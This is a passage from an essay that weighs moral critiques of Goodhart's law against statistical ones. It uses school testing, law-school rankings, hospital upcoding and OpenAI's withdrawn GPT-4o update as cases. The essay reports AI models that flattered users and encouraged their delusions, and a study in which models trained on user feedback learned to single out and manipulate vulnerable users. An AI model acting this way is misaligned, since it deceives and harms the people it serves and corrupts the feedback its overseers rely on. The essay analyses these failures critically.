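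Finnis and Grisez might refuse even that comparison, but Grisez has moral norms that can serve a similar purpose. He says that a doctor is guilty of partiality if he accepts harsh side effects for his patients that he wouldn't accept for people he loves. The head could ask whether she would accept a school without music for her own children. If she wouldn't, Grisez can say, without adding up any goods, that it is wrong to choose that timetable for other people's children.

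Other Christian critics are less strict. Leo XIV's sentence about making one dimension absolute implies that a school that taught only mathematics would be worse than a more balanced one. Francis could hardly complain about the effects of the technocratic paradigm without making similar comparisons.

| Result | What it requires of the goal |
|---|---|
| Omitted features fall to their minimum | Nothing |
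| The outcome misses the best possible state | A set of best states |
| The outcome is worse than the present | A judgement that the present is better than any feasible state in which some omitted feature is at its minimum |
| The outcome is worse by 1.75 | A number for each state, fixed except for the choice of unit and zero point |
| The top method is worth half its score | A number in the same units as the score |

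The critic is right about the regressional result in the last row. The equation U = V + X adds the goal to an error, which makes sense only if the goal is a number.

Part of the result still holds if a second test replaces V. Suppose the scores on both tests follow bell curves with a variance of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The method that scores highest of a hundred on the first test then averages 3.55 on that test and 1.77 on the second. The head doesn't have to believe that either test measures an amount of learning. Without V, she can't say how much learning her pupils lost to luck. But if one method is better than another and luck reverses the order of their scores, she will still pick the worse one.

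Causal failure can be restated the same way, because practice can raise scores on one test but not another. Adversarial failure requires only a publisher or teacher whose goals differ from the head's.

The objection weakens some of the experimental evidence. Gao and colleagues defined the goal as a quantity, their gold score, so their curves can't show that what people want from a chatbot is also a quantity. The objection applies less to the medical study by Mahmoud and colleagues, because its panel mostly chose which of two answers it preferred.

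### When there are no right weights

An education authority could have tests of mathematics and music that contain no errors and that nobody can cheat on, and it would still have to decide how much each subject counts. Say one school scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in music, and another scores 60 and 55. If the subjects count equally, the first school ranks higher, by 120 to 115. If music counts double, the second ranks higher, by 170 to 160. The authority can't find out which weights to use by doing more testing.

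Neth treats a similar case as ignorance. True value might be a weighted sum, αx + βy, and people who don't know the weights might use x + y as a proxy. Finnis and Grisez hold that no such weights exist. In the statistical model, the proxy U gets closer to the true value V as the errors shrink, and with no errors the regressional failure disappears. If goods can't be summed, there is no true total for U to approach, and a single score will misrepresent these schools however much the authority spends on it. The critic therefore has a reason to expect a mismatch that isn't available to the statistician, who always defines error relative to some true value.

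The authority could publish the two scores separately, without adding them. Neth agrees that several indicators may work better than one, though they can still leave out whatever nobody can measure.

This argument supports the measurement claim but gives little support to the ranking claim. An authority that puts efficiency last still has to choose weights if it wants a single score. The argument also doesn't apply to every Goodhart failure. The designers of the robot arm only wanted a red block on top of a blue one. They had no goods to weigh against each other, and their reward still failed.

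Grisez concedes that people rank goods when they choose. Those who go to war for freedom, for example, then say that war was a lesser evil than losing freedom. He objects that such a ranking comes with the choice and so can't have guided it. An authority that publishes a league table of schools has made such a choice for every school on it.

### When people adopt the score as their own

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives a secular account of what can happen next. In value capture, a person or group with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution. The simplified version comes to dominate their decisions, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances. Nguyen's example is a couple on a European holiday who wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits.

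Nguyen's main case is the *US News and World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, some schools trained corporate lawyers and others trained activists, and applicants had to think about which kind of school they wanted. The ranking put all the schools on one scale. Schools that dropped a few places lost donations and applicants, so most gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen says perverse incentives could explain this without any change in the administrators' own values. Most students' values did change, because they came to want the "best" school and took "best" to mean the highest-ranked.

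These students resemble Augustine's travellers, who forgot about home, but Nguyen explains their behavior without appealing to sin. A clear number leads people to overlook vaguer considerations, and they often welcome it because it motivates them. He doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He thinks its drawback is that institutions design their measures to be easy to count across many people, so the measures fit no one in particular. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead.

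Nguyen makes an exception for people who keep a proxy under control and occasionally check whether it still serves what they care about. A head with sound ends does this, so value capture can't explain her failures. But he also describes *application capture*, in which an academic still sincerely says that he values wisdom, yet judges each of his articles by its citations. A head could likewise believe that she wants learning but treat scores as the only evidence of it. So we can't verify that her ends are sound just by asking her what she wants.

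Neth proposes that proxy failure explains why value capture is often bad. That works if we judge the captured person by her old values, but a head teacher who has come to want test scores for their own sake is getting what she wants, so nothing has gone wrong by her new values. Grisez could reply that knowledge is a basic good and a test score isn't. Nguyen looks instead at how people's lives go once they have adopted the new value, and mentions people who keep chasing step counts even when it hurts their knees.

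## What does the moral critique explain that structure does not?

The four mechanisms begin with a designer who has already chosen a proxy and is optimising it. They don't explain why she chose that proxy, why she optimised it so hard, who got hurt, or why nobody stopped her. Neth acknowledges that people may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy, but says those reasons lie outside his model. A moral critic can look for them in what people care about most. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a good test case because the company and its employees have described the decisions behind it in unusual detail.

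### An update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the plan had potential.

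OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

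A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 7.1 to 6.9, if approval counts for 30% of the total, but the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8, if approval counts for 40%.

This looks mostly like a causal failure, because flattery raises approval without making the answer more useful. It could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a model that flatters. The company's published guidelines had already ruled flattery out. According to the guidelines, as quoted in Fortune, the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

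The new version also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares the results. But these tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so this one partly measured what the training had just increased. Employees who spend time talking to each new model provided a more independent test, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and to keep them talking.

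OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and now says this was "the wrong call".

### Two reasons to watch the same number

A critic might say that OpenAI ranked popularity above its users' welfare when it decided to launch. But a company with good goals could have made the same decision. The managers had good results on several measures, while the testers had a concern they couldn't state very precisely. If the managers trusted the numbers because they thought them better evidence of what helps people, they made a mistake about evidence.

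The company's actions before and after the launch are better evidence of its priorities. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said that people who tried the flattering version were more likely to return to it daily.

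OpenAI's spokesperson says the company watches return rates as a proxy for usefulness, because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But OpenAI also benefits directly from high return rates, since it needs paying users and billions of dollars from investors. A head teacher with sound goals, by contrast, watches test scores only because they are evidence of learning. Once people come back because the chatbot flatters them, return rates are no longer evidence of usefulness, but OpenAI has as much financial reason as before to watch them.

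This helps to explain why a company might keep using a proxy after seeing it fail. The head who wanted learning and the head who wanted scores acted differently only once they knew the scores were misleading. OpenAI learned that its own proxy was misleading in April 2025, and its record since then is mixed. It withdrew the update within days, but its most vocal users hated the update, so withdrawal served both the company's reputation and its users' welfare. It then restored a March version that was also sycophantic, because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

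In August 2025, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Users protested, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

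Some of these decisions may have had innocent motives. Better mathematics also helps users, and one man told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. The table gives a rough judgement of what better priorities would have changed.

| What happened | If OpenAI had had sound ends |
|---|---|
| Training favoured flattery once approval counted for enough | The same |
| The A/B test looked good | The same |
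| The launch checks didn't include sycophancy | Probably different, because a test was possible |
| Managers overrode the testers | Could have gone either way |
| OpenAI went back to another sycophantic version | Could have gone either way |
| It set a new target for daily users after people had come to harm | Probably different, or at least with a second target for their welfare |

### What the launch checks left out

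Paragraph 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, on how tools embody choices in what they measure, ignore and optimise, fits this case well. OpenAI condemned flattery in its written guidelines, but its launch checks counted approval and did not test for flattery. The checks were a better predictor of which model the company would release than the guidelines were.

Still, Leo's sentence supports a moral criticism only where the designer could have measured the missing thing and didn't. Sycophancy meets that condition, since OpenAI already had researchers working on it but hadn't yet made their work part of the launch process.

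Convenience is part of the explanation too. Thomas and Uminsky point out that short-term quantities, such as clicks, are much easier to measure than long-term ones. Google, for example, took hours spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happy with what they found. A former YouTube engineer says this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that other media are lying watch more YouTube. A company that cared more about its viewers would have had more reason to pay for a better measure, even though choosing an easy one isn't greed.

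### Who gets hurt

A proxy can fail badly for a few people while the average improves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

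Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 10,000 people, of whom 200 are vulnerable. With the old version, half of each group comes back every day. With the new one, 52% of the ordinary users come back, as do 90% of the vulnerable users, who are growing more deluded. The overall rate rises from 50% to 52.8%, so the test looks like a success. But the chatbot is harming 80 of the 276 extra people who return. Arithmetic explains how an average can hide them, but the company chose to judge the chatbot by that average.

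OpenAI had some warning that heavy use could be a bad sign. It had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harm, which continued through the spring and summer.

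A product may also harm people who never use it. In The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. If her account is right, she was among the people GPT-4o harmed most, yet she had no way to rate the responses he received.

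Neth's model can represent her as a feature that the proxy leaves out, but it can't explain why the proxy included users and not her. A critic can say that users bring in revenue and she doesn't. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that users are much easier to ask.

### Who chose the goal?

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV warns that aligning AI with human values, without public debate about those values, lets a few people impose their own morality. This would be a problem even if Goodhart's law were false. If OpenAI had a perfect measure of whether ChatGPT follows its guidelines, no proxy would fail, but OpenAI would still have written the guidelines for everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and concedes that a single default personality can't suit them all. In the statistical models, V is whatever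 the designer wants, so the models don't address whether she should be the one to decide.

The thumbs-up button gave a huge number of people a say, and some of them used it to reward flattery, while the testers who objected were a few employees. One could therefore call the button the democratic part of the process, but a click records only whether someone liked an answer, not whether they want a chatbot that tries to please them. Nobody has to give reasons or hear from the people such a chatbot might harm. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, seems to have seen part of the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes her as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

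Thomas and Uminsky recommend involving a range of people in choosing and using metrics, especially those whom a system will affect most. That is close to what Leo wants. Public debate can make a decision more legitimate, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision, and it might not have led to a safer chatbot. In August 2025, users argued in public about GPT-4o, and they got it back.

### After the first warning

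People had warned of this failure before it happened. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. Williams and Carroll had warned against using this kind of feedback as a training target, and OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

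The mechanism was the same in 2025 as in 2021, since people liked flattery just as much. But by 2025 a developer had much less excuse for failing to check for flattery. Such a failure was what Aquinas calls negligent ignorance, and OpenAI can't claim ignorance at all since publishing its own account in May 2025. A moral critic can explain this change in blame, which statistics doesn't address.

OpenAI acted on what it had learned by promising to include sycophancy in its launch checks and to block a launch over qualitative doubts even when the A/B tests look good. The second promise goes further than the technical repair of adding a check, because it puts qualitative doubts ahead of good test results. A critic can fairly call that a better ranking of goods, and it would have stopped the April update.

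But responsibility doesn't depend on proving a bad motive. The woman suing over her former partner alleges negligence, a defective design and a failure to warn. In a negligence claim, the main question is whether a company took reasonable care, whatever it valued most. Courts may soon rule on much more of OpenAI's conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on a single day in October. Even a ruling against the company won't by itself establish that OpenAI ranked growth above its users, because it could have been careless about something it sincerely valued.

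### Would a charity do any better?

The moral critique risks being able to explain anything. The critic blames greed when a company's proxy fails, and pride or a technocratic mindset when a charity's does. To avoid this, the critic needs evidence of people's priorities that doesn't come from the failure itself. OpenAI's attention to return rates qualifies, because it began two years before the update. The critic should also say in advance what would count against the critique, such as finding that projects with and without commercial pressure fail equally often when they use the same proxy in the same way.

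American hospitals offer a fairly direct comparison. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays a hospital partly according to the code the hospital gives each patient's illness, a proxy for the care the patient needs. Some hospitals "upcode", or choose a code that pays more than the illness justifies. Silverman and Skinner, in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, looked at pneumonia and other respiratory infections between 1989 and 1996. The share of patients with the most expensive code rose by 10 percentage points in not-for-profit hospitals, 23 in for-profit ones, and 37 in hospitals that had converted to for-profit status.

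All these hospitals faced the same payment rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the for-profit ones exploited it more. An incentive works better on people who want what it offers. But the desire to enrich shareholders can't explain the 10-point rise in hospitals that had no shareholders. If ownership were the only difference between the two stable groups, it would account for 13 of the 23 points, and the other 10 would have happened anyway.

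Ownership probably wasn't the only difference. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals in markets with many for-profit hospitals upcoded almost as much as their for-profit competitors. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, found that hospitals with more room to upcode were more likely to replace their management with a for-profit team. A badly designed proxy can therefore lead hospitals to bring in the managers most willing to exploit it. Those managers' priorities then explain the gaming, but the proxy helps explain why people with those priorities are in charge.

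Priorities may matter more for what hospitals do with the money they gain from gaming. Both not-for-profit and for-profit hospitals gamed Medicare's extra payments for unusually costly patients, the for-profits more aggressively. According to Penn LDI's *Penn's Mark Pauly Calls on States to Revive Hospital Competition*, death rates at the not-for-profit hospitals improved modestly. The for-profit hospitals moved the gains off their balance sheets with no effect on patient care, and at the largest of them, pay for the top executives rose from $6 million to $12 million.

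England's public health service shows that gaming can occur without shareholders. In the 2000s, the government set a target for emergency department waiting times, under a system that researchers described as targets with "an element of terror". Thomas and Uminsky recount that some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, or left patients queuing in ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. A critic could blame ministers for caring more about the target than about patients, but would need evidence of their motives beyond the queues themselves.

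For AI, nobody appears to have published a comparison of projects with and without commercial pressure that holds the training method fixed. The closest study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), traced sycophancy through the training of three small open models. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from a nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 comes from a company, Hugging Face. On questions where the user had stated an opinion, both nonprofit models sided with the user 93.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for SmolLM3.

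This counts against the idea that a model flatters people only when its maker wants to profit from them. It isn't decisive, because some of the training text came from commercial models, which may have passed on their own tendency to flatter. The study also partly supports the critic. Most of the sycophancy was there before the developers trained the models on people's preferences between answers, so the researchers blame developers' choices of training data more than users' tastes.

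Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four chatbots' consumer apps with the versions the same companies sell to software developers. They asked about personal conflicts and counted how often the chatbot spared the user's feelings when criticism seemed due.

| Chatbot | Consumer app | Developer version |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
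| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

A critic who thinks companies flatter people most where they want people to keep coming back would have predicted the first three results but not the fourth. Klem and Peters couldn't identify what in the apps caused the difference, and companies make money from both versions.

A better test would look at launch decisions. Researchers could collect cases, presumably available in company records, in which a new model scored well but experienced testers objected to it, then compare how often teams with and without growth targets released the model anyway. If the two rates were the same, the critic would lose the best explanation of why OpenAI overrode its testers.
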